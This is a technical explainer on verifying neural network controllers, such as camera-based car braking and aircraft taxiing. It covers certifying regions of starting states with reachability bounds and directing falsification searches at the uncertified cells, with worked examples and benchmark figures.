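# Using certified safe regions to direct the search for failures in learned controllers

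## What the method does and why it combines proof with simulation

A learned controller is a control program, usually a neural network, that gets its behaviour from training instead of from rules written by an engineer. Such controllers can brake cars, steer taxiing aircraft and help aircraft avoid each other. Before deploying one, engineers need to know whether any starting situation leads to an accident. There are two standard ways to check. One is to simulate the system from many starting situations and watch for accidents. The other is to compute limits on everything that can happen from a whole region of starting situations, and prove that no accident lies within those limits.

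The combined method proves regions of starting situations safe where this takes little computation, excludes them from the search, and runs its simulations on the rest. Whether this is worth doing depends on how much searching the proofs save and on what guarantee the engineer can still give after proving some starting situations safe and only searching the others.

### A car that must stop

Take a car driving towards a stationary obstacle. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analyse a benchmark of this kind in which two numbers make up the state: the distance $d$ to the obstacle in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. Twenty times a second one neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a second network turns that estimate and the speed into a braking command $u$ between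 0 and 1. One step of the physics is then

$$d' = d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v' = v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u),$$

so the car slows at 2.53 m/s² when the controller leaves the brake alone and at 7.93 m/s² when it brakes fully.

The new distance changes the next image, which changes the next command, which changes the speed and distance after that. This cycle, in which the controller and the physical system affect each other at every step, is called the *closed loop*. Checking the network on single images would not be enough, because an error in judging distance that is harmless in one step may do a lot of harm when it recurs for two seconds.

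The *initial set* contains all the starting states from which the system must be safe. In this example, these are all combinations of a distance from 0 to 60 m and a speed from 0 to 30 m/s. The *safety property* is the condition that every run must meet, in this case that the car never reaches the obstacle.

The *horizon* is the number of time steps over which the claim of safety holds. In this benchmark it is 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds. Every run ends within the horizon, because even a car at 30 m/s that never brakes rolls to a stop in 30/2.53, or about 11.86, seconds. Other systems have no such natural end. For an aircraft taxiing down a runway, the second case in the same work, the horizon is 16 seconds, and a proof over that horizon does not show that the aircraft stays safe afterward.

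A *disturbance* is an outside input, such as wind or sensor noise, that can differ at every step. In the braking benchmark, the disturbance is variation in the image at a given distance, caused by things like lighting and weather. The analysis lets this variation take a new value at each step, so a single starting state can lead to many different runs. The state counts as safe only if none of them ends in a collision.

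In symbols, let $X_0$ be a set of starting states and $X_t$ its *reachable set* at step $t$, meaning all the states the closed loop can be in at that time, whatever the disturbances do within their range. With $A$ for the unsafe states and $T$ for the horizon, $X_0$ is safe when

$$X_t \cap A = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

For some states in the initial set, physics alone determines whether the car crashes. At 10 m/s the car needs about 6.5 m to stop under full braking and about 20 m if it only coasts. It will therefore hit an obstacle 5 m away whatever the controller does, and it will always stop before one 25 m away, because the controller can only brake. Between about 6.5 m and 20 m, the outcome depends on the network. At 20 m/s that range starts at about 26 m and extends to the edge of the initial set.

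### What a simulation can show and what a bound can show

*Falsification* is a search by simulation for a run that violates the safety property. Finding one proves that the simulated system can fail from that starting state, and anyone can replay the run. Ten thousand runs without a violation show only that those ten thousand combinations of starting state and disturbances are safe, out of infinitely many. States between the tested ones may behave differently. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) point out in *NExG* that two neighbouring states can have diverging trajectories, for instance because the system switches modes in a different order. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, accordingly class falsification among the methods that give weaker guarantees than formal verification.

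Proof works on sets of states instead of single runs. The exact reachable set of a neural network in a feedback loop usually takes too much computation to find, so the analysis computes an *over-approximation*, which is a set that contains the reachable set and may be larger. It does this by propagating lower and upper bounds through the network and the physics. If the larger set stays clear of the obstacle at every step, so does the exact one, and one computation covers infinitely many runs.

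When the larger set touches the obstacle, the computation doesn't show whether a collision can happen. For example, all runs from a region might stop between 2 m and 4 m short of the obstacle, while the computed bounds on the stopping point extend from 7 m short to 1 m past it. The bounds then include a collision that no run can produce, and a simulator could search the region forever without finding one.

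The one exception is when the over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe states at some step, because every run then fails and no simulation is necessary. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses this by computing lower and upper bounds on the *robustness* of a set of runs. Robustness is negative for a run that violates the property and otherwise measures the margin by which the run satisfies it. The whole set is safe if the lower bound is above zero, every run in it fails if the upper bound is below zero, and the result is inconclusive if zero lies between the bounds.

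### The procedure

1. **Partition.** Cut the initial set into boxes, called *cells*. The braking benchmark has a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.
2. **Certify.** Compute an over-approximation for each cell over the whole horizon and compare it with the unsafe states.
3. **Remove.** Take the cells that passed out of the search.
4. **Search the rest.** Run falsification on what is left, the *uncertified region*.
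5. **Report.** List the certified cells, the failures, and the cells where neither a proof nor a failure turned up.

Step 3 is justified only if the analysis in step 2 is *sound*, meaning that it never certifies a cell as safe when the cell contains a failure of the analysed model. An unsound analysis does more harm here than it would on its own, because the simulator then skips the cell containing the missed failure.

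### Three verdicts, and why "not certified" is not "unsafe"

A cell is *certified* when the analysis has proved that no run starting in it fails, for a stated model, range of disturbances and horizon. It is *falsified* when the search has found at least one failing run that starts in it. Otherwise it is *unresolved*.

A falsified cell may still contain safe states. Akinwande and colleagues mark the whole cell unsafe anyway, which is cautious because it can only make the certified region smaller than the truly safe one. A *mixed cell* contains both safe and failing starting states, so no improvement in the bounds will certify all of it. In a *loose cell*, all the states have the same outcome, but the bounds are too wide to show it. When an analyst can't certify a cell, she usually can't tell at first whether it is mixed or loose.

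The literature generally avoids the word "unsafe" when a method merely fails to prove safety. The verification algorithm in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018) can output only SAFE or UNCERTAIN. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), which also divides the state space into cells, treats a cell without a guarantee as "inconclusive" because an unsafe state may be reachable from it.

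The grayscale version of the braking benchmark shows unusually clearly how often such a cell is really safe, because two verifiers of different strength have checked the same 10,000 cells. The earlier verifier, by Cai, Fan and Bak, dates from 2025, and the one by Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell.

| Verifier | Certified | Falsified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
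| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

The earlier verifier could not decide 3,868 cells, which covered 38% of the initial set. Of these, 3,867 turned out to be safe and one contained a failure, so an undecided result did not mean that a cell was probably dangerous.

But a search had already found no failures in those cells. The earlier verifier's proofs alone leave 7,331 cells uncertified, and 3,464 of them (47%) contain a failure. So on this benchmark, an uncertified cell had a roughly even chance of containing a failure before the search, and was almost certainly safe if the search found none. The proportions will differ for other systems and bounds.

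If a collision means that the distance reaches zero, then by the equations above, even full braking from the first step cannot prevent one in about 32% of the initial set. Most of the 3,464 falsified cells therefore come from starting states where a collision is unavoidable, not from mistakes by the network. The number of falsified cells is a poor measure of a controller unless it excludes the cells that no controller could have made safe.

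### Where the idea comes from

The idea of testing only what a proof has left open is older than its use on neural controllers. When a program verifier runs out of time or meets arithmetic it cannot handle, engineers commonly discard the partial proof and test the whole program. In 2015, Czech, Jakobs and Wehrheim's *Just Test What You Cannot Verify!* instead used the partial proof to build a *residual program* containing only the execution paths the verifier had not covered. One of the paper's small examples computes either the sign of a number or whether the number is even, depending on a flag. Once the sign branch is proved, the testing tool receives only the evenness branch. The paper shows that the original program is safe exactly when the residual program is safe, so removing the verified paths neither hides errors nor introduces new ones.

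Their measurements on seven programs were mixed. The number of generated tests fell from 16 to 6 for one program, but rose from 48 to 79 for another with one way of building the residual program, because removing the proved paths can make the remaining code longer. In four of the seven cases, testing the complete program after the partial proof took less total time than building and testing the residual program, because the testing tool was fast and building the residual program was slow. The same can happen with controllers when simulations run quickly.

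A year later, Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz applied the idea in *Guiding Dynamic Symbolic Execution toward Unverified Program Executions* to a test generator that finds inputs that take a program down a new path. They made it abandon tests that lead only to executions a static analyser has already verified. This guidance cut testing time by up to 52.4% and test suite size by up to 19.2%, compared with running the two tools without it.

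Christakis and colleagues record each assumption next to the proof that depends on it, and discard a test only where the assumptions hold. In one example, a program adds a deposit to a bank balance, and the only error occurs when the sum grows too large for the computer's integer format. An analyser that assumes such overflows never happen will find no error. If the test generator then treats the code as fully verified, it discards the one test that would have exposed the error. Similarly, a cell certified for still air should stay in the search if the car or aircraft will meet wind.

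*Model Checker Execution Reports* (Castaño, Braberman and colleagues, 2016) addresses the last step of the procedure, the report. When a verification is interrupted, the tool it describes shows the user which classes of behaviour it has checked exhaustively and where it stopped exploring, rather than only that time ran out.

A tool can list a program's branches, but a car's starting states form a continuum, so the method for controllers needs to partition them into cells. *RampoNN* falls between these two cases. Its controllers, for a water tank and an engine, are ordinary code, and a neural network models the physical system. Tsujio and colleagues divide up the set of possible branch sequences in that code, discard those that the bounds prove safe, and direct the falsifier at those that remain uncertain.

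### Certify first or simulate first

*RampoNN* follows the order of the numbered list, but other published pipelines reverse it. Akinwande and colleagues first simulate densely sampled starting states in every cell, which they describe as the part of their procedure that takes the least computation, and then compute bounds only for the cells where no run failed. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on applying a neural network verifier to control problems, also recommends starting with a quick search for a counterexample. It then recommends computing bounds once, repeatedly splitting whatever the bounds could not decide, and searching again inside the pieces. The tutorial adds that other orders are possible.

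The tutorial's pipeline stops at the first failure it finds, which suits a designer who wants a yes or no on one condition but is no use for mapping an initial set. The pipeline of Akinwande and colleagues does produce a map, with the same three verdicts as certifying first. But it runs simulations in every cell before computing any bounds, so the proofs save no simulations in the opening sweep. Simulating first reduces the number of proofs instead, and on the grayscale benchmark 3,464 cells never needed one.

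## Certifying a single cell

*Bound propagation* computes the over-approximation that certifies a cell. It passes lower and upper bounds through the controller, then through the physics, and repeats this up to the horizon.

### One step, repeated to the horizon

The analysis starts with the cell as the box $R_0$. At each step $t$, it has a box $R_t$ that contains every state the system can be in. It bounds the controller's output over this box to get a range $U_t$ of possible commands. It then puts $R_t$, $U_t$ and the range of the disturbance through the equations of motion, encloses the result in a new box $R_{t+1}$, and checks whether that box contains any unsafe states. If no box up to the horizon contains an unsafe state, the analysis certifies the cell.

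Soundness follows by induction. Every run starts in $R_0$. If a run's state lies in $R_t$, its command lies in $U_t$, so its next state lies in $R_{t+1}$. Therefore, no run leaves the boxes.

No formula gives the camera image for a given distance, so Cai, Fan and Bak, who introduced the braking benchmark, replaced the camera with a network that generates images. This network takes the distance and four numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, which represent the variation between images at the same distance, and produces a 32 × 32 pixel image. The perception network reads that image and passes its estimate to the braking network, which has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. For the analysis, the three networks form a single network with six inputs (distance, speed and the four extra numbers) and one output.

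On this benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues stop the forward computation as soon as the outcome is clear. The analysis fails at the first step where the lower bound on the distance is zero or less, and succeeds at the first step where the upper bound on the speed is zero or less, since the car has then stopped in every possible run.

### A worked example

A system with a single state variable shows where the bounds become loose. Let

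$$x' = x + 0.5\,u, \qquad u = -\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

The controller is a network with two ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Its output always equals $-x$, but the analysis does not assume this. The run starts in $[1, 2]$, states below −0.5 are unsafe, and the horizon is two steps.

On $[1, 2]$ the first neuron outputs a value between 1 and 2 and the second outputs 0, so $u$ lies in $[-2, -1]$. The smallest next state combines the smallest $x$ with the smallest $u$, which gives $1 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 0$. The largest is $2 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 1.5$. The first box is therefore $[0, 1.5]$.

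On that box $u$ lies in $[-1.5, 0]$, and the same calculation gives $[-0.75, 1.5]$. The second interval extends below −0.5, so the analysis does not certify the cell.

The true dynamics are $x' = x - 0.5x = 0.5x$, so the true sets after one and two steps are $[0.5, 1]$ and $[0.25, 0.5]$. Both are far from the unsafe states, so this is a loose cell. The error came from combining $x = 1$ with $u = -2$, although the network only outputs −2 when $x = 2$. Each step makes the computed interval 1.5 times as wide and halves the width of the true set, so after two steps the computed interval is nine times as wide as the true set.

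Cutting the cell at 1.5 and analysing each half separately is enough to repair this:

| Starting set | After one step | After two steps | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| $[1, 2]$ | $[0, 1.5]$ | $[-0.75, 1.5]$ | no |
| $[1, 1.5]$ | $[0.25, 1]$ | $[-0.25, 0.875]$ | yes |
| $[1.5, 2]$ | $[0.5, 1.25]$ | $[-0.125, 1]$ | yes |
| True set from $[1, 2]$ | $[0.5, 1]$ | $[0.25, 0.5]$ | |

Splitting the cell in half no longer works at the third step, where the lower bounds of the two halves fall to −0.6875 and −0.625 and both fail certification. Three equal pieces are enough for a horizon of three steps, but ten steps need 58, even though the system is safe and only gets safer with time.

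### What linear bounds keep

Plain intervals give the range of $u$ but not which $x$ produces each value. Linear bounds keep this relationship by bounding the output with linear functions of the input. On $[1, 2]$ the first neuron's input is always positive, so it outputs $x$, and the other neuron is always off. The linear bounds are therefore exact, $u = -x$, and substituting them into the equation of motion gives $x' = 0.5x$. The cell $[1, 2]$ maps to $[0.5, 1]$ after one step and $[0.25, 0.5]$ after two, so the analysis certifies the whole cell without cutting it.

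The substitution matters more here than the quality of the network bounds. The interval $[-2, -1]$ is already the exact range of $u$, so a perfect network verifier would return the same interval, and an analysis that passed only this range to the physics would still produce $[0, 1.5]$.

Linear bounds stop being exact when a neuron's input can be either positive or negative. For an input $z$ between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$, the usual bounds are

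$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z - a)}{b - a}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose the cell in the example is $[-1, 2]$, so that both neurons can switch. The bounds on $u$ then give

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)x - \tfrac{1}{3} \;\le\; x' \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\right)x + \tfrac{1}{3},$$

and over the cell $x'$ lies between $-1 + \alpha/2$ and $2 - \alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the result is $[-1, 2]$. With $\alpha = 1$ it is $[-0.5, 1]$, which happens to be the true set. Plain intervals give $[-2, 2.5]$.

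Every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the value that gives the tightest one. α-CROWN does this by gradient steps, with a separate slope for each neuron that can switch. Stopping the optimisation early gives a looser bound, but it is still valid.

### Carrying the bounds across steps

With several state variables, a box also loses the relationships between them. Suppose a controller brakes harder the closer the car gets to an obstacle. After a few steps, the cars that started closest are also the slowest, but a box around all the possible states has a corner where the car is both closest and fastest. The next box must also cover the states reachable from that corner, so the overestimate grows with each step.

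*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this step-by-step boxing *concrete reachability* and offers *symbolic reachability* as an alternative. Symbolic reachability writes the bounds at every step as linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, and turns them into numbers only at the end. This keeps track of the relationships between variables and between steps, but takes more computation. It also needs a first pass with boxes, because the linear bounds on each neuron are valid only over a known range of inputs.

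Both use an algorithm called CLIPPER, which treats the whole closed loop as one large network. The controller appears once for every time step, with the physics between one copy and the next. The physics is the hard part because standard tools for linear bounds support a fixed list of operations and cannot directly bound a coupled term such as speed times the cosine of the heading. CLIPPER computes lower and upper values for such a term at the points of a grid, then fits one plane below all the lower values and another above all the upper ones. It then handles the term like any other neuron.

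CLIPPER then works through a list of subproblems, starting with the whole cell:

1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute its linear bounds.
2. If the bounds prove the property, drop the subproblem.
3. If a failing run turns up, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise split the subproblem in two and put both parts back.

When the list is empty, the cell is certified. CLIPPER can split the starting state, a single neuron, or the state at a later step, and it picks whichever it estimates will tighten the bound most. Splitting at a later step is useful because the boxes have often grown by then. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, it gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the starting states, and took about 15 to 25% more time.

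Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve problems from a 2025 competition for verification tools. The required property holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER proved it in six. On a problem where a small vehicle has to drive to a target, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while two older tools that encode the same loop as an integer program took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, took 13 seconds, probably because the set of possible positions turns with the vehicle and an upright box fits a long, tilted set badly.

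### What tighter bounds cost

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured the trade-off between tightness and time on four systems with camera-based controllers. They kept everything else fixed and exchanged only the method that bounds the network:

- **Interval bounds** keep one lower and one upper number for each neuron.
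- **LiRPA** is a library for linear bounds. They used a mode that carries the bounds forward through the layers and makes a backward pass only where it pays, which avoids a separate pass for each of the 9,216 pixels.
- **CROWN** traces every neuron's bounds back to the input.
- **Star sets** describe a set by a centre, a list of directions, and linear constraints on how far the set extends along them.

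Tightness was measured by the width of the computed robustness interval, because a cell stays undecided as long as that interval contains zero. Each entry below gives the average width and the time per box in seconds.

| System | Interval bounds | LiRPA | CROWN | Star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.695 (0.07 s) | 0.013 (0.81 s) | 0.010 (53 s) | 0.010 (894 s) |
| MountainCar | 0.315 (0.08 s) | 0.171 (1.11 s) | 0.143 (71 s) | 0.161 (767 s) |
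| Pendulum | 1.533 (0.10 s) | 0.847 (1.07 s) | 0.545 (74 s) | 0.571 (373 s) |
| Braking | 1.960 (0.13 s) | 0.624 (1.85 s) | 0.231 (98 s) | 0.205 (149 s) |

The braking system in the last row differs from the benchmark described above. It has different constants, starts 6 to 8 m from a stopped vehicle at about 6 m/s, and runs for two seconds. Its robustness is a distance in metres that measures how well a run satisfies the property. Interval bounds leave an uncertainty of almost 2 m in this distance, and star sets leave about 20 cm.

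LiRPA takes 11 to 14 times as much computation as intervals and narrows the result by a factor of 1.8 to 53. CROWN takes 53 to 70 times as long as LiRPA, and on CartPole and MountainCar it narrows the result further by less than a third. In the time of one CROWN call on the braking system, LiRPA could handle the same box cut into 7 × 7 pieces. Geng and colleagues chose LiRPA because covering an initial set takes thousands of calls. CROWN or star sets make more sense for a few cells that are hard to certify, especially in the braking system, where they cut the width by about two thirds.

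These are averages over only ten boxes per system, and the boxes range from 1% to 10% of the width of the initial set. The spread is often as large as the average. The widths also include the real variation between runs from the same box, which no verifier can remove, so the ratios understate the differences in avoidable error.

In the small example above, all of the looseness came from the physics step. To see whether this is typical, Geng and colleagues replaced the bounds on the network with its actual range of outputs, estimated from a dense grid of inputs. This removed 67% to 78% of the excess width on average. The network's share was 36% to 62% for the smallest boxes and 83% to 96% for the largest. For a camera-based controller, then, tightening the network bounds helps most when the cell is large, but tightening the physics step is at least as important when the cell is small.

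### Starting from the unsafe states

Forward bounds must hold over the whole horizon, and they loosen as the boxes grow. *Backward analysis* starts from the unsafe set and over-approximates the set of states from which the closed loop can reach it. It certifies a cell that does not overlap this over-approximation.

Forward and backward analysis can also be combined. Akinwande and colleagues compute forward bounds up to an intermediate step, then use backward analysis to show that no state within those bounds can reach the obstacle in the time left.

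In the worked example, the forward box after one step was $[0, 1.5]$. With $x' = 0.5x$, a state drops below −0.5 in the next step only if it is already below −1. The box contains no such state, so the original cell is proved safe without a cut, even though the forward box was three times too wide.

But the backward step also needs tight bounds on the network's output. If the analysis shows only that $u$ is at least −1.5 on this box, every state below 0.25 could still become unsafe, and the proof fails.

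### Marking cells on a grid

Another way to stop errors from growing is to divide the state space into a fixed grid and analyse it one cell at a time. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* applies this to a taxiing aircraft, whose state consists of its distance from the centreline and its heading error. For each of the 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, a network verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the controller can choose, and the equations of motion then give a region that contains all possible next states. Every cell that overlaps this region counts as a successor.

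The rest is bookkeeping. Let $F(c) = 1$ mean that a run from cell $c$ may reach an unsafe state. Every unsafe cell gets a 1, and for the others

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \in \text{successors of } c} F(c').$$

The marks spread backwards from the unsafe cells until no new cells are marked. A cell that still has $F(c) = 0$ is safe, and one with $F(c) = 1$ is undecided. For the aircraft, the undecided cells on the runway lie near its edges, and in them the aircraft points away from the centreline and probably has too little time to turn.

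The worked example shows how much this can help. Cut the range from −0.5 to 2 into five cells of width 0.5, and use plain intervals for one step from each:

| Cell | Next states |
|---|---|
| $[1.5, 2]$ | $[0.5, 1.25]$ |
| $[1, 1.5]$ | $[0.25, 1]$ |
| $[0.5, 1]$ | $[0, 0.75]$ |
| $[0, 0.5]$ | $[-0.25, 0.5]$ |
| $[-0.5, 0]$ | $[-0.5, 0.25]$ |

No cell has a successor below −0.5, so all five are safe for any number of steps. Propagating the same crude intervals from the starting set took 58 pieces for ten steps. The grid does better because it cuts the reachable set back into small cells after every step, so errors in one step do not widen the intervals in the next.

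However, the grid has to cover every state a run might visit, and its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 128 divisions per variable, four variables need 268 million cells. Rounding outwards to whole cells also creates paths that no real run can follow. Cai, Fan and Bak reduce this effect on the braking benchmark by bounding several control steps at once before returning to the grid. They report a limit of three steps, because the combined network grows with each step.

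In *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) ran into the rounding problem on a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They wanted to prove that the car always reaches the top. If the possible next states of a cell overlap the cell itself, the analysis can't rule out that the car stays there forever. They kept dividing such cells, mostly where the car is slow, and ended with 341,523 cells.

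Their experiment also shows why the bounds on the controller have to come from a proof. In each cell they determined which of three commands (push left, push right, do nothing) the network could give. Testing 100 random points per cell took 173 seconds and missed one command in one of the 341,523 cells. The verifier ReluVal found them all in 73 seconds. Even one missed command matters because the marks spread from cell to cell, so a single missing connection can make a whole chain of cells look safe.

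### Certificates that need no network analysis

For some starting states in the braking benchmark, physics settles the outcome whatever the network does, because the car always slows by between 2.53 and 7.93 m/s². In continuous time, a car at speed $v$ that never brakes rolls for $v^2/(2 \times 2.53)$ metres, and one that brakes fully stops after $v^2/(2 \times 7.93)$. A state is therefore safe under every controller if

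$$d > \frac{v^2}{5.06},$$

and lost under every controller if

$$d < \frac{v^2}{15.86}.$$

The initial set has an area of 60 × 30 = 1,800. The rolling distance reaches 60 m at a speed of $\sqrt{60 \times 5.06} \approx 17.42$ m/s, so the safe part has the area

$$\int_0^{17.42}\left(60 - \frac{v^2}{5.06}\right)dv \approx 697,$$

or 38.7% of the total. The lost part has the area

$$\int_0^{30} \frac{v^2}{15.86}\,dv = \frac{30^3}{47.58} \approx 567,$$

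or 31.5%. Only the remaining 29.8% depends on the network.

These formulas need a small correction before they can serve as certificates. The benchmark updates the car's position every 0.05 seconds using its speed at the start of the step, so the car travels about $0.025\,v$ metres further than in continuous time. A car at 17 m/s that never brakes rolls 57.1 m by the formula and 57.5 m in the benchmark. If it started 57.3 m away, the uncorrected test would certify it as safe, but it would crash in the benchmark. With the correction, the shares are 38.5% safe, 32.2% lost and 29.3% open.

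A cell passes the test if its worst corner, the one with the shortest distance and the highest speed, passes. For cells with speeds from 9.9 to 10.2 m/s, the worst corner is at 10.2 m/s, where the car can roll 20.8 m. The cell from 21.0 to 21.6 m is therefore safe, but the cell from 20.4 to 21.0 m remains uncertified.

Akinwande and colleagues use the same argument under the name *kinematic lemma*. They applied CLIPPER to the 3,868 cells that Cai, Fan and Bak had left undecided. CLIPPER can certify a cell by the lemma, which takes microseconds to check, or by concrete or symbolic reachability. It certified 1,116 of these cells, and the lemma must account for nearly all of them. By the corrected formula, 3,776 of the benchmark's 10,000 cells pass the lemma's test. Cai, Fan and Bak had certified only 2,669 cells in all, so at least 1,107 of those they left undecided pass it. That leaves about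 ten cells for which CLIPPER needed to analyze the network.

Something similar may be true of the later procedure, which decided every cell. Akinwande and colleagues attribute 3,774 of its certified cells to backward analysis, almost exactly the number that pass the physical test. This suggests that most of these proofs needed no information about the network, although similar counts do not prove that the cells are the same. On the colour version of the benchmark, backward analysis certified 4,216 cells, at least 440 of which must depend on what the network does.

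A certificate that follows from the physics alone is as valid as any other, so the search can skip the cell. But it is not evidence that the controller is good, because it would still hold if the network were replaced with one that never brakes. Anyone judging a controller by its certified area should first exclude these cells.

How much physics alone can certify also depends on the system. A car that only has to stop is safe under even the worst controller if it starts far enough away. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s is at most 10 m from the edge of the runway, and a bad enough controller could steer it off within seconds. Unless the steering command is tightly limited, physics alone cannot certify any cell over a 16-second horizon.

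Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's *Compositional falsification of cyber-physical systems with machine learning components* (2019) analyses the system once with a perfect learned component and once with a worst-case one, then searches for failures only where the two analyses disagree. It skips regions where the system is safe even with the worst-case component, because they contain no failures, and regions where the system fails even with a perfect one, because the learned component doesn't cause those failures.

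In the braking benchmark, a perfect component could mean a perfect distance estimate, which is a weaker assumption than full braking from the first step. The braking network would still set the command, and it might brake too late even with the exact distance. A search for perception errors would then exclude some of the 29.3% that physical limits do not rule out, because the car crashes there without any perception error.

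## Dividing the initial states under a time budget

The looseness of the bounds grows with the size of the cell. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, proved a limit on it for plain interval bounds on a network. If the input box has width $w$, the computed output range is wider than the true one by at most

$$\gamma\,w, \qquad \gamma = \xi^L \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert W_\ell \rVert,$$

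where $L$ is the number of layers, $W_\ell$ are their weight matrices and $\xi$ is the steepest slope of the neurons' activation function (1 for ReLU). The constant can be very large for a deep network, but halving the box always halves the limit. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) relies on the same effect: as the cells shrink to points, interval bounds become exact.

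Smaller cells require more verifier calls, though. Cutting each of $n$ axes into $k$ pieces gives $k^n$ cells, so 100 pieces per axis make 10,000 cells in two dimensions and 100 million in four. If the verifier takes one second per cell, the two-dimensional grid takes under three hours and the four-dimensional grid takes more than three years.

Most of those small cells are unnecessary. Suppose that on the braking benchmark the line between safe and failing states rises steadily, from short distances at low speeds to long distances at high speeds. It would then cross at most 199 of the 10,000 cells. Every other cell would contain only safe states or only failing states, so larger cells could cover those regions wherever the bounds are tight enough. In $n$ dimensions the number of cells on the boundary grows roughly as $k^{n-1}$, compared with $k^n$ for the full grid, but that is still on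 the order of a million cells in four dimensions.

### Uniform grids and adaptive splitting

A uniform grid uses one cell size everywhere. Adaptive splitting starts with larger cells and cuts only those that the verifier could not decide.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, divided the initial states into a grid and then split the cells that failed. They analysed a neural version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. A run starts when the other aircraft, the intruder, crosses a detection circle with a radius of 8,000 feet. Both speeds are fixed, so the start depends only on where the intruder crosses the circle and on its heading. Clavière and colleagues cut the circle into 629 arcs of 80 feet and the headings into 316 ranges of 0.01 radians, which gives 198,764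 cells. When a cell failed, they halved its box in both position coordinates and in heading, then tried the eight pieces, for up to two rounds of splitting.

The analysis took about 12 days on a 24-core machine and proved 90.3% of the initial states safe. Most of that time was spent on intruders coming from the left or right, where each 500-foot stretch of the circle took about 50,000 seconds and the proofs covered about 75% of the initial states. Elsewhere, each stretch took about 1,000 seconds or less, and the proofs covered 85% to 100%.

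The eight-way split was probably wasteful. An 80-foot arc of such a large circle is almost straight and usually runs along the diagonal of its box. Cutting the box into quarters leaves most of the arc in two of them, so about half of the eight pieces contain almost no starting states. Halving the arc and the heading range would have produced four useful pieces. For future work, Clavière and colleagues propose splitting only the most influential variable and adding a falsifier for the states they could not prove safe.

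Xiang and colleagues start from a single cell and use simulations to choose where to cut. In their example, a network predicts the position of a robot arm's hand from its two joint angles, and the task is to bound all possible positions. They run 1,000 simulations and draw a box around the results. If a cell's computed output range lies inside this box, cutting the cell cannot tighten the overall bound, so they don't cut it. They bisect the other cells until the output ranges fit inside the box or the cell's width falls below 0.01. This took 397 cells and 0.14 seconds. A uniform grid of 16,384 cells gave the same range in 4.4 seconds.

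That saving does not carry over directly to a map of safe starting states, because the method bounds the outputs of all cells together. If some of the simulated runs fail, the box around the simulations extends into the unsafe states. The rule would then stop cutting any cell whose bounds lie inside the box, even if a smaller cell could be certified. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) instead chooses when and where to partition using an estimate of how quickly the computed boxes grow or shrink over time.

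Sadraddini, Shen and Bastani (2019), in *Polytopic Trees for Verification of Learning-Based Controllers*, divide the initial states without a grid. They pick a starting state not yet classified as safe or unsafe, simulate the system from it, and grow a region around the run within which the closed loop is linear and every state has the same outcome. They add the region to the set of safe or unsafe states and pick again. They argue that this scales better than a grid in high dimensions. The method requires piecewise-linear dynamics and no disturbances.

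### Which cell to check next

The order in which the verifier processes cells matters if time runs out before it has decided them all. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues takes cells from a stack, so it can spend time on a cell that has little effect on the final bound. *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2020) replaces the stack order with a greedy one, always splitting the cell whose computed range extends furthest beyond the simulated outputs.

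On a small random network, with two seconds of computing and the same linear bounds, the greedy order reduced the excess area by more than 79%. It did worse than the older order with 100 calls on a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, where the error of its bounding box was 0.053 against 0.012. On a much deeper network, the greedy order had the smaller error, at 0.118 against 0.203.

Cell volume is an obvious criterion for certifying as much of the initial set as possible. *BernBRS* (2026), a method for backward analysis, always takes the pieces with the largest estimated volume. But large cells are also the hardest to certify, so Geng and colleagues weight a cell's volume by how likely the verifier is to decide it.

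To estimate this, they first simulate 1,000 runs from random starting states and fit a *Gaussian process* to the robustness of those runs. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that interpolates between samples. For each starting state $s$ it gives a predicted robustness $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$. The simulations take about 1.5 seconds. The priority of a cell $X$ is then

$$p(X) = |X| \cdot \min\left\{\frac{\min_{s \in X} |\mu(s)|}{W_{\text{parent}}},\; 1\right\},$$

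where $|X|$ is the cell's volume and $W_{\text{parent}}$ is the width of the robustness bounds that the verifier computed for the larger cell it came from.

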